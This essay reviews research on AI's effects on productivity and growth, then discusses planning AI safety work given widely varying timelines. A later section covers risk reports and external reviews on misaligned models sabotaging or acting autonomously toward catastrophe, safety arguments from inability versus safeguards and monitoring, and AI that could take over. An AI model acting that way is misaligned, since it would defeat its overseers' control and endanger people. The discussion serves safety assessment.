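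Yotzov and colleagues found similar results in a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, which Imas summarizes in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a running review of the research. About 70% of the executives' firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

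Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 financial executives, mostly in late 2025. Asked directly, the executives said on average that AI had raised their firm's labour productivity by 1.8% in 2025. Their answers about how AI had changed revenue and employment implied much smaller gains, of about 0.8% in finance and other high-skill services and 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services. The executives expected these gains to roughly double in 2026.

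Baslandze and colleagues think the two measures differ mainly because revenue rises later than the improvement that produces it. The executives may also be overestimating the improvement. In an experiment by the research group METR, which Imas also summarizes, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks and were allowed to use AI on a random selection of them. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. The study was small and used tools from early 2025, so it is weak evidence about today's AI, but people may still be no better at judging how much AI helps them.

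Output per hour in American business (excluding farms) has grown 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019 and 2.2% a year since 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025) gives an initial estimate of 2.7% growth for 2024.

The government first reported that productivity grew at an annual rate of 1.4% in the second quarter of 2026, then raised this to 2.1%. In early November it reported 3.6% for the third quarter, above the 2.8% forecasters had expected, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *U.S. Nonfarm Productivity Jumped 3.6%, Well Above Forecasts* (2026). On 8 December it raised the third-quarter figure to 4.9%, the highest in six years.

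Quarterly rates look dramatic because they are calculated as if one quarter's growth continued for a year. The December revision raised the level of output per hour by only about 0.3%, and raised growth over the four quarters from 2.1% to 2.4%, almost the same as the average since 2019. Manufacturing productivity has grown only 0.3% a year since 2019, and it fell 0.1% over the past year.

### Has the payoff begun?

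In February 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist who helped develop the J-curve, argued that AI had begun to raise productivity. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) sets out his reasoning. The government had just cut its estimate of the jobs that American employers added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while output had kept growing at a healthy pace, so output per worker must have been higher than previously thought. Brynjolfsson estimated that productivity grew about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the past decade, and concluded that the economy was moving from an investment phase into a "harvest phase".

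The revision to jobs can explain only a small part of the 2.7% productivity growth. It removed about 400,000 jobs from a total of nearly 160 million, which raises estimated growth by about a quarter of a point. Growth in 2024 had also looked just as fast. Brynjolfsson's J-curve model doesn't predict a harvest phase now, either. Spending on AI is roughly doubling in a year, which in the model should make the statistics understate productivity by more and more. Any gains now visible would have to be big enough to outweigh that effect, and he may be right that they are.

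Brynjolfsson cautioned that it would take several more periods of strong growth to confirm a new trend. He also said that most businesses still used AI for minor tasks, while a small group of "power users" had automated whole streams of work. The same month Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, said he still could not find signs of AI in the data on employment, productivity or inflation. Slok said a J-curve might explain this, but that it also might not.

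Unlike Brynjolfsson, Carollo and colleagues judge that AI's effect on productivity growth has been small so far, and that the recent pickup probably reflects causes that predate the spread of generative AI. They did most of their analysis in June 2026. They think AI will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity, and that most of the transition is still to come. They and Brynjolfsson therefore disagree mostly about which stage the transition has reached, a question forecasters have also struggled to answer for solar power.

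Industry data give some support to both sides. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, found that a small set of industries accounted for most of the pickup since late 2022. Industries that used AI more tended to grow faster, but AI adoption explained little of the overall change. Syverson's comparison of industries gave similar results. The national accounts have no line for AI, as Highfill and Samuels (2026) note in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, so estimates of its effect have to be indirect, and they vary with the model.

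The economist Jason Furman, who had doubted that AI's effects were visible in the data, compared productivity at the end of 2025 with the Congressional Budget Office's forecast from January 2020. Output per hour was 2.2% higher than forecast, or less than 0.4 points a year over six years. If the forecast was otherwise about right, the combined effect of everything unexpected since then, including AI, the pandemic and remote work, was 2.2%, which puts a rough limit on AI's contribution. Furman nevertheless came to agree with Brynjolfsson that AI was probably contributing, partly because of the studies of individual businesses. Imas, who also reports Furman's figures, changed his mind at about the same time.

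Forecasters who learn as slowly as those of the 1990s did would have raised their estimates of trend productivity growth only slightly. Suppose a forecaster put trend growth at 1.5% a year at the start of 2024 and added 11.5% of each surprise to that estimate. After growth of 2.7%, 2.7% and 2.4%, the estimate would be about 1.8%. That caution would be a mistake if Brynjolfsson is right, but so far the evidence favours the Federal Reserve staff's view. Growth in the latest year was about the same as the average since 2019, and three of those seven years came before ChatGPT.

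### One formula, two forecasts

The formula that produces such different forecasts comes from Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who used it in a 2024 paper. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used it in another paper the same year. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets their assumptions side by side. The formula multiplies four numbers:

TFP gain = share of output from tasks AI can affect × share of those tasks worth doing with AI × labour's share of their cost × saving on that labour

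For every $100 of output, it works like this:

| Step | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Output from tasks AI can affect | $20.00 (20%) | $60.00 (60%) |
| Part of it where firms find AI worth using | $4.60 (23%) | $30.00 (50%) |
| Labour's share of that | $2.46 (53.5%) | $17.10 (57%) |
| Saving from AI | $0.66 (27%) | $6.84 (40%) |

Acemoglu expects AI to raise total factor productivity (TFP) by 0.66% over ten years, while Aghion and Bunel expect 6.8%. The gap comes from four assumptions. Acemoglu's forecast rises to 2.0% with Aghion and Bunel's figure for the share of tasks AI can affect. Adding their figure for the share of those tasks worth doing with AI raises it to 4.3%, and adding their cost saving raises it to 6.4%. The rest of the gap comes from their different figure for labour's share.

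Forecasters multiply several inputs together, so modest disagreements about each input can produce very different forecasts. If three of the inputs could each be 1.5 times too high or too low, the highest forecast is about 11 times the lowest, slightly more than the ratio between the two papers' forecasts. Aghion and Bunel's forecasts range from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, and the lowest equals Acemoglu's main forecast.

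The largest disagreement is about which tasks AI can affect. Acemoglu argues that most of the tasks AI might do are either of little value or beyond what it can yet do reliably. Aghion and Bunel start from a study of the tasks that GPT-4, a 2023 language model, could perform with other software built around it. Acemoglu's figure for the tasks AI can affect now looks low, because models do many tasks that they could not do reliably in 2024. This progress affects his other inputs less directly, because a capable model may still not be worth using if a firm has to check its work.

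The share of tasks worth doing with AI is partly a forecast of how far along the S-curve firms will be at the end of the ten years. On a logistic curve with a growth rate of 0.3, adoption takes about four years to rise from 23% of its ceiling to 50%. Acemoglu and Aghion could agree on how widely firms will eventually use AI and still disagree about this input if one expected the midpoint four years later than the other.

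The formula gives only the total gain after ten years, not its timing. A gain of 6.8% could arrive evenly, at 0.7% a year, or almost entirely in the last three years. Even if every input is right, the formula can't show how much of the gain will have arrived by 2029.

### What economists, AI staff and the public expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, researchers in AI policy, the general public and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. The median respondent in every group expected American GDP to grow 2.5% a year. Government agencies and private forecasters typically expect 2.0% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run.

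The respondents did not get to this forecast by doubting AI. Karger and colleagues described three levels of capability that AI might reach by 2030:

- In the slow case, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- In the moderate case, AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
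- In the rapid case, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory.

A capability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as people. Economists on average gave a 61.4% chance to the moderate or rapid case. Assuming the rapid case, economists forecast GDP growth of only 3.5%, and experts as a whole forecast about 4%. The experts also expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI causing about half of the fall, or around 10 million lost jobs.

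Karger and colleagues found that forecasters disagree about the economy mostly because they have different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to it. Disagreement about how fast AI will improve, which several people have suggested as the explanation, accounted for less. Economists' forecasts that assumed rapid AI progress also varied much more than their ordinary forecasts.

Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. If a forecaster expects growth of 2.3% without the rapid case and 4% with it, raising the chance of the rapid case from 10% to 50% moves the overall forecast only from 2.5% to 3.2%. If two forecasters both give the rapid case a 20% chance and expect 2.3% growth without it, but one expects 3% growth with it and the other expects 15%, their overall forecasts are 2.4% and 4.8%.

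Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) discusses the economist Tom Cunningham's collection of published forecasts, which divides forecasters into "AI insiders" and economists. The two groups' forecasts are far apart in that collection, but in the survey, differences between groups were small compared with differences within them. The people at AI companies who publish forecasts may expect larger effects than their colleagues do. A survey that reports medians would also hide a minority who expect explosive growth.

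### Three scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents a model of the American economy that turns assumptions about AI into figures for growth, wages and unemployment. It illustrates the model with three scenarios, without assigning them probabilities or choosing one as a forecast. Korinek, Jones and their colleagues work with the Anthropic Institute, part of the company that makes the AI model Claude. The MIT Stone Center put the scenarios' inputs into a version of Acemoglu's formula.

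| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Fall in the cost of work done with AI | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| TFP gain by 2030 | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32% higher |

Each input in the extreme scenario is about two to three times as large as in the modest one, but the TFP gain is nearly twenty times as large. GDP rises by more than TFP because cheaper AI leads companies to invest in more capital. By 2030 in the extreme scenario, GDP is growing 15% a year, which would double the economy in about five years. Nearly one in five people in cognitive occupations is unemployed by then, and pay in those occupations is 11.5% lower than it would have been without AI, while pay in all other occupations is 34% higher.

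The extreme scenario differs from the rapid case in Karger's survey, for which economists forecast growth of 3.5%, because it specifies how much firms use AI. Karger and colleagues described only what AI could do and warned respondents that firms might be slow to use it. Korinek and colleagues assume that firms will use AI for 60% of the work it affects by 2030. Much of the gap between 3.5% and 15% therefore comes from different views of how much firms will use AI within just four years.

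Almost all of the difference between the three scenarios appears after 2027. Korinek and colleagues point out that AI's muted effect on jobs so far fits both a modest future and the very beginning of an extreme one. A forecaster in late 2026 is much like someone looking at the first few years of mixer sales, when towns with very different ceilings have almost identical sales.

Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports that Anthropic's economists think the next year or two could reveal which path is unfolding, unless other economic shocks obscure it. That seems plausible for the model's inputs, because surveys can measure how much work firms do with AI before it affects GDP. GDP and productivity will take longer to reveal the path. If the gap between the substantial and modest scenarios opened over three years, annual growth would be about two percentage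 points higher in the substantial scenario. Other influences typically move annual productivity growth by about 1.5 points, so one year of higher growth would be weak evidence for that scenario, but three would be fairly convincing. One year of growth near 15% would be enough to confirm the extreme scenario.

Some early signals are ambiguous even when they fit a scenario. In the extreme scenario, labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. The government's measure, which it calculates differently, fell to 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since its records began in 1947. But labour's share had been falling for years before generative AI, so a forecaster would need to see a much faster fall to count it as evidence for the scenario.

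The model leaves out several things that could change the outcome in either direction. It has no robots, so AI affects only cognitive work, and it has no financial crises or catastrophes. It ignores the further losses that may follow if people who lose their jobs spend less. It leaves out some of the feedback between AI and research, so AI's contribution through new ideas stays well under 1% of labour productivity by 2030 in all three scenarios. Korinek and colleagues say this is probably an underestimate.

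### The case against double-digit growth

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, published the same month, argue that growth above 10% a year is "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years. They think 4 to 5% is a more reasonable baseline, and that even this would be massive. They think an explosion in AI's capabilities is already happening, and cite OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, but they doubt that these capabilities will turn into GDP quickly.

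Nolan lists five conditions that Moll thinks would all have to be met. Automation would have to spread much faster than it ever has. People would have to keep spending on whatever AI makes cheap, and demand would have to absorb all the extra output. There could be no major cyber incident that damaged trust and investment. AI would have to start improving itself through automated research.

The condition about spending matters because each product's weight in GDP growth depends on its share of spending. Suppose a service makes up 10% of people's spending, AI cuts its price by 90%, and people buy twice as much of it. The service then makes up about 2% of their spending. Another 90% fall in its price would add far less to growth than the first, unless people found many new uses for it.

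Economists call a related problem "weak links". If mixing dough takes 10 of a bakery's 50 weekly hours, a machine that mixes instantly lets it make the same bread in 40 hours. Output per hour rises 25%, and improving the mixer can't raise it any further. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the economist Charles Jones notes that people now have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive. He thinks AI may well speed up growth, but that weak links will probably slow the acceleration.

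How much weak links slow growth depends on how many of them AI can replace. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) discusses a paper by Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which AI raises output by 4% by 2040 and a growth explosion is perhaps detectable after 2100. Coey objects that little in their model is specific to AI. A model based on past automation assumes that AI will leave people as many bottlenecks as earlier machines did, which is the point in dispute. Korinek's model, which Jones helped to build, also includes weak links, but growth still reaches 15% in its extreme scenario because that scenario assumes AI takes over a lot of work very quickly.

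Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes an even more optimistic model. In the model, world output grows 12% a year once AI has automated 40% of tasks, even with obstacles such as uncertain investors and workers who are slow to change jobs. That is similar to the fastest growth in East Asian economies in the twentieth century. The result doesn't directly conflict with Moll and Imas, because it describes growth at a given level of automation, while their argument is about timing.

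Moll's list of conditions is less decisive than it looks. The five conditions are not independent, because AI that improved itself rapidly would also get cheaper and easier to use, and so would probably spread faster. If each had a 60% chance of holding, the chance of all five would therefore be higher than the roughly 8% it would be if they were independent. The five may also not all be necessary, since an economy could recover from a serious cyber incident and still grow very fast a few years later.

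Moll has bet money on his view. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms of a bet on whether American GDP per person will rise at least 15% in a year by the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that it will, against $240,000 from Moll and Andrew Ho. Growth is measured from the previous peak, so a rebound from a deep recession wouldn't count. At these odds, MacAskill's side breaks even if the chance is 20%. The bet suggests that his side puts the chance above 20% and Moll's side puts it below, though MacAskill's side might also want better odds because money could be worth less to them if growth is explosive.

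Combining beliefs like these into one number can mislead. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance of 15% growth and an 80% chance of 2% growth. The average is 4.6%, which falls within the range that Moll and Imas consider reasonable. But they think growth will probably be 4 to 5%, whereas this person is sure it won't be. Over ten years, growth of 2% makes an economy 22% larger and growth of 15% makes it four times as large. Growth of 4.6% makes it 57% larger, which matches neither outcome. The median forecast, 2%, is no better because it leaves out the possibility of explosive growth. Anyone using such a forecast needs the separate outcomes and their probabilities.

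### How far the comparison with electricity holds

Many economists who expect modest effects rely on history. Respondents to Karger's survey cited adoption lags and the usual effects of general purpose technologies. Baily, Byrne and colleagues argue that generative AI is a general purpose technology and will raise productivity, but that the economy has historically been slow to integrate revolutionary technologies. Electricity is the standard example, since factories took about forty years to get most of its benefits.

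Access to AI is much less of an obstacle than access to cheap power was. A factory in 1905 might wait years for a power line, while any office with an internet connection can use AI now. AI prices are also falling much earlier than power prices did. Nolan reports that businesses in Ramp's data paid 41% less on average for a million tokens, the units in which AI companies sell text, in August 2026 than in March. Part of that fall came from businesses choosing cheaper models, so it overstates how much any one model's price fell.

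Money already spent on old equipment should also matter less with AI. If a steam mill's owner could have had an electric mill's lower running costs for a small subscription, without building anything, switching would have saved money right away. Baslandze and colleagues found that small firms' AI spending goes mostly to subscriptions and other running costs, while larger firms also spend on hardware and on adapting the tools.

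However, a firm can subscribe to AI tools without reorganizing its work. A Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard, also in Imas's review, covered 25,000 workers in 11 occupations that AI could affect. In firms that provided chatbots and training, 93% of workers had used AI at work and 19% said it saved them more than an hour a day. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, the study found no effect on earnings or hours and ruled out effects larger than 2%. The data end in 2024, before AI systems could carry out long tasks on their own. Even so, these firms resemble a factory in 1910 that had electric motors but still used them to turn line shafts.

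AI may shorten the reorganization by writing the software needed for it. In three experiments with nearly 5,000 programmers, those given an AI assistant completed about 26% more pull requests (batches of code submitted for colleagues to review). The assistants in those experiments were far weaker than today's. But the success rate for building working software fell by about 5.5 percentage points, and Imas notes that faster programmers still wait for code reviews and meetings. A company that can get new software in a week instead of a year still has to decide who will use it and whose job it changes.

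Training is another part of the job that software doesn't replace. In a study of more than 12,000 European firms, Aldasoro and colleagues estimated that using AI raised labour productivity by 4%, with larger gains in firms that spent more on training. Unlike electric motors, AI could in principle teach people to use it, but none of these studies measured whether this shortens the time a firm needs to adapt.

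Some delays come from waiting for things to happen in the world. A Swedish trial randomly assigned women to have their mammograms read with or without the help of AI. In 2023 the researchers reported that AI cut the work of reading the scans by 44% without detecting fewer cancers at screening. They still had to wait to see whether more cancers would appear between screenings, which would suggest that the AI had missed them, and a more capable model would not have shortened that wait. The result, from nearly 106,000 women, came out in January 2026, and there were 12% fewer such cancers in the AI group.

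Data centres are also slow to build. They need buildings, chips and memory, and Carollo and colleagues found that prices had risen sharply for some of these inputs. A shortage of computing power could hold back AI as the lack of power lines held back factories, though it would affect heavy users most.

The comparison with electricity is weakest for research. Electric motors made factories more productive, but they did not design better motors. AI now helps write the code and run the experiments that produce the next AI, and Baily and colleagues describe generative AI as a method of invention as well as a general purpose technology. If this feedback is strong, AI could improve so quickly that firms never finish adapting to one version before a much better one arrives. Rapid improvement might speed up diffusion, because each version would need less help from people, or slow it, because managers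 who expect better AI next year have a reason to wait.

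## Planning AI safety work without a date

AI safety is the research and policy work meant to stop AI from causing a catastrophe. The people doing this work want to finish before AI is powerful enough to cause one, so they can't delay the way a manager can delay buying AI when a better version is expected next year. Anyone who starts an eight-year project is betting that AI won't be that powerful before the project ends, and published forecasts of when it will be differ by decades.

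### How far apart the dates are

Each date below is a forecast for a specific milestone. The philosopher Toby Ord collects several of these forecasts and adds his own in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026). Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts and superforecasters about AI that outperforms a top-tenth professional at non-physical work. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (roughly, "Will the AGI 2027 forecast be scored?"), adds that the AI was allowed to cost at most five times as much as the person.

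| Forecaster | Milestone | Median date (10% to 90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, in January 2025 | AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything | "most likely" 2026–27 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | November 2027 (January 2027 to April 2030) |
| Eli Lifland | Automated Coder | January 2030 (June 2027 to October 2070) |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI as good as top experts at virtually all mental tasks | 2030 (2027 to after 2050) |
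| Toby Ord | AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, and that doubles the rate of scientific progress | 2038 (2029 to about 2126) |
| Ege Erdil, co-founder of Epoch AI | AI that can do all remote work | 2045 |
| Panel of superforecasters | AI better than top professionals at non-physical work | 2047 |
| Panel of experts | the same | 2050 |

The panel's dates, from the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), assume that the milestone comes this century.

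The forecasts differ partly because they define the milestone differently. Kokotajlo expects the coder more than two years before the all-round expert. But even for the same coder, his 90% date and Lifland's are 40 years apart. Both assume that companies go as fast as is technically possible, so a law or a voluntary pause would make the coder arrive later than they forecast.

Other dates come with too little information to compare. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that experts expect superintelligent AI may arrive "as soon as next year", which gives only the earliest date in a range. The *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its predictions with "AGI 2027", without a definition. Lee asks how anyone will score it in a year. The report does score its past predictions, with two of the ten from the year before rated right, five partly right and three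 wrong.

Individual forecasters also change their minds quickly. Kokotajlo's median for the coder moved from late 2029 at the start of 2026 to mid-2028 by April. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the change mainly to faster-than-expected progress in AI coding. By August his median was November 2027, two years earlier than at the start of the year.

One of their methods shows why a small disagreement about the present becomes a large one about the date. It starts from uplift, the number of times faster that programmers work with AI, and assumes that the amount above 1 doubles at a steady pace:

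months left = doubling time × log₂((final uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now 2, that uplift minus 1 doubles every 5 months, and that an Automated Coder would have an uplift of 20. Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026, which gives May 2028. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in an April survey, and starting from 4 gives September 2027. METR measured an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which it thought was too low, and starting from 1.2 gives May 2029. So forecasters who agree on everything except how much AI helps programmers today can differ by 20 months.

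### Ord's case for broad timelines

Ord thinks people should stop choosing between early and late arrival and spread their probability over decades. Well-informed people disagree, and anyone who settles on a narrow range has to believe that their equals rarely judge the question better than they do. Individual forecasters are also unsure. Kokotajlo is known for early dates, and his most likely year for expert-level AI is 2028. But he gives only a 27% chance that it will have arrived by then and a 10% chance that it will take more than about 25 years. Epoch AI summarized a set of leading estimates in 2023, and every 80% range was at least 50 years wide.

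The argument from disagreement is the weaker of the two. Forecasters who use different definitions can disagree without being unsure of anything, and if most of them lean the same way, a mixture of their views will lean that way too. The second argument doesn't have this problem because it rests on how unsure each forecaster is about a single milestone.

Ord warns against using the uncertainty as an excuse. A mayor told that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't carry on as if it won't, even though experts think an eruption is unlikely. The mayor also can't wait for the experts to agree, because they probably won't until the eruption starts. Forecasters took about five years to recognize that productivity growth had accelerated in the 1990s.

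The chance that AI will arrive first often reduces the value of a person's long project less than it seems to. Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to have an effect, from planning to reaching readers, and he gives transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of coming within five years. The book therefore keeps 80% of the value it would have if AI were no concern. He once hesitated to write *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on threats to humanity's survival, because he feared that AI might come first, but he now often meets people who say it led them into the field. He guesses that when a person's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI.

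A community can do several things at once, so Ord wants it to hold a portfolio of work suited to different arrival dates. He thinks governments and academics should prepare more for early arrival, but suspects that people already working on AI safety are counting on it rather than only guarding against it. He'd like more of them to found research fields and organizations, train students and do basic research. This work also has to stay useful as politics and the industry change. If AI becomes transformative in 2035, the American president will be someone elected after the next one, the leading AI companies may be different, and voters may feel very differently about regulation. Projects built around today's politicians and companies would be less useful then.

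One reader who discussed the essay online objected that Ord's examples of a civilizational change (AI that could take over, half of all people permanently unemployable, technological progress at double speed) might happen years apart, and that people would argue about whether each had happened. Ord conceded that the examples were vague but saw no precise substitute. Even with a forecast of when AI can do 99% of remote jobs, a planner must still work out how that date relates to the deadline for safety work, and the date can depend on a few jobs that people keep for legal reasons.

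Another reader thought the portfolio should include more effort to delay AI, as a hedge against AI arriving before the research is finished. That seems right, since a delay makes every slow project more likely to finish, but this work adds uncertainty about whether anyone can delay AI.

### Three dates and two projects

In this invented example, a foundation has $10 million and thinks AI will become transformative in 2028, 2032 or 2046. It can pay for tests of current AI systems, which produce useful results within a year, or for training researchers in a new field, which produces nothing for eight years and so helps only if the date is 2046. In that case, $1 million of training does three times as much good as $1 million of testing. Both have diminishing returns, with four times the money doing twice the good.

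If the foundation spends x million on testing and y million on training, and p is the chance of 2046, the expected good is

√x + 3p√y

The split is best when an extra dollar does equal good in either project, which means y/x = 9p². The next table compares this split with the plan of a foundation that treats its median date as certain.

| Chance of 2028, 2032, 2046 | Median | Best amount for training | Amount when planning for the median | Expected good lost |
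|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 2028 | $2.6m | $0 | 14% |
| 30%, 30%, 40% | 2032 | $5.9m | $0 | 36% |
| 20%, 25%, 55% | 2046 | $7.3m | $9m | 2% |
| 10%, 10%, 80% | 2046 | $8.5m | $9m | under 1% |

Planning for the median does worst in the second row. The foundation drops the training because 2032 is too soon for it, and so loses all the benefit the training would have had in the 40% of cases where there was time. When the median is late, planning for it loses little on average, but it leaves only $1 million for testing if AI arrives in 2028.

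The median plan is also unstable. If the chance of 2046 rises from 49% to 51%, the foundation moves $9 million from testing to training, even though the best amount for training rises only from $6.8 million to $7.0 million. Forecasters whose medians move by two years in eight months will often cross such a threshold, and a research field can't survive funding that repeatedly stops and restarts.

The best split also depends on what other funders support, because the first dollars in each project do the most good. In the second row, with a 40% chance of 2046, the best split could change once other funders are included.

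| Others already spend | Best amount for testing | Best amount for training |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | $4.1m | $5.9m |
| $10m on testing | $0 | $10m |
| $10m on training | $8.2m | $1.8m |

The amount others have already spent on a project can matter more than the probabilities. Someone who gives AI only a 20% chance of arriving in 2046 should still put $5.3 million into training if others have already put $10 million into testing. So a person can believe that AI will probably arrive early and still be right to work on a project that is useful only if it arrives late.

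Most people can't split their careers among projects as finely as a foundation can split its grants. Someone who has to choose one project should multiply the slow project's value by its chance of finishing in time. If that chance is 40%, the slow project has to be at least two and a half times as valuable as a quick one that is sure to finish.

### The neglected middle

Researchers used to argue about whether to study present-day AI or the AI of the distant future. In *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society*, Baum (2020) noted that both camps skipped the years between, and he knew of only two earlier publications devoted to that period. Baum calls AI near-term if it exists or if developers have a clear path to building it, and long-term if it has at least human-level general intelligence. Medium-term AI is anything between the two.

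These definitions don't set how long the middle lasts. It is nearly over if Amodei's dates are right, and has about twenty years left if the superforecasters' are.

Baum proposed that there is a medium-term period that matters both to people who care about AI's present problems and to people who worry about superhuman AI, because today's problems will persist into it and it will shape what comes later. He also considered a possible "dead zone", a period too unclear to interest the first group and too tame to interest the second. The longer human-level AI takes to arrive, the less of today's technology and politics will last until then, and the larger the dead zone is likely to be.

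His best evidence comes from long-lived institutions. The United Nations Security Council still has the five permanent members it got after the Second World War, and the IPCC, founded in 1988, still assesses the climate. A body that governments set up for today's AI could therefore still be working when human-level AI arrives, whether that takes five years or thirty. He found less support elsewhere, because governments seemed unlikely to agree to a strong global regime and he couldn't tell whether AI companies would cooperate on safety by themselves.

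Baum also asked whether research toward human-level AI would be profitable along the way, which would make it harder to govern. He left the question open, but much of the answer is now clear, at least for revenue. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized revenue of $100 billion by July 2026.

Some work helps at almost any date. Baum mentions getting computer scientists and policymakers to talk to each other, encouraging developers to take responsibility for the effects of their work, and making current systems safer in ways that later systems can build on. Suppose testing does 1 unit of good whenever AI arrives, training does 3 units if it arrives in 2046 and none if it arrives in 2028 or 2032, and a third project does 2 units in 2046 and 0.8 in either earlier year. The third project isn't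 the best one for any single date. But if there is a 40% chance of 2046, its expected value is 1.28 units, compared with 1.2 for training and 1 for testing, so a person who can do only one of them should choose it.

### A judgement of low risk that will lapse

Some safety work has a deadline set by someone else's judgement. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a catastrophe. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned models (ones whose goals differ from those their developers intended) as low, up from very low.

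METR reviewed that rating in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They worked only from the company's internal version of the report, so they may have missed both reassuring and worrying evidence.

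A model might be safe because it can't do serious harm, because people would stop it, or because it isn't inclined to. A safety judgement based on good safeguards or good goals might still hold for the next model. One based on inability stops holding once a model can do such harm, and predicting when that will happen requires a forecast like those in the first table. Anthropic lists the possibility of sudden capability changes as models grow among the limitations of its own analysis.

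Testing the models more often helps only to a limited extent. In June METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5, then a new Anthropic model, on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, a judgment based partly on the trend in earlier models.

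In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models had posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research. METR had seen a lot of confidential data by then, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that much of the evidence Anthropic kept out of the published version had several plausible interpretations. So almost four months after the date in question, evaluators with unusual access still couldn't tell whether the models had crossed the threshold.

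Ord compares this situation to hikers climbing into a cloud. They can see exactly where it is from the valley, but once the mist starts to thicken they can't agree on whether they are inside. So the work needed to replace the argument from inability, such as better monitoring and better ways to check a model's goals, has a deadline that may be close and that nobody will notice passing. Researchers should treat this work like the foundation's quick project and aim for something usable within a year, even if they expect transformative AI in the 2040s.

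### The case for betting on early arrival

Recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too slow. Todd, who writes about AI and careers, scored 18 months of them in October 2026. In August 2025 he had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed that by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054, but AI did so in less than two years.

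Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated the pace of AI progress the most, that AI experts also underestimated it, and that only the heads of AI companies tended to overestimate it. Developments the company heads expected in six months usually took six to 18. Nobody has checked whether the same ratio holds over longer periods, but applying it to Amodei's forecast of 2026–27 would allow any date up to about 2034.

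Forecast errors that keep running in one direction, like those for solar power, are partly avoidable, so a planner should move the panel's dates earlier to correct for them. How much earlier is less clear, because Todd's scores are mostly for benchmarks and revenue. He also says that most forecasters, himself included, were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment by now. His evidence therefore bears more on when an Automated Coder will arrive than on the changes to the world that Ord has in mind.

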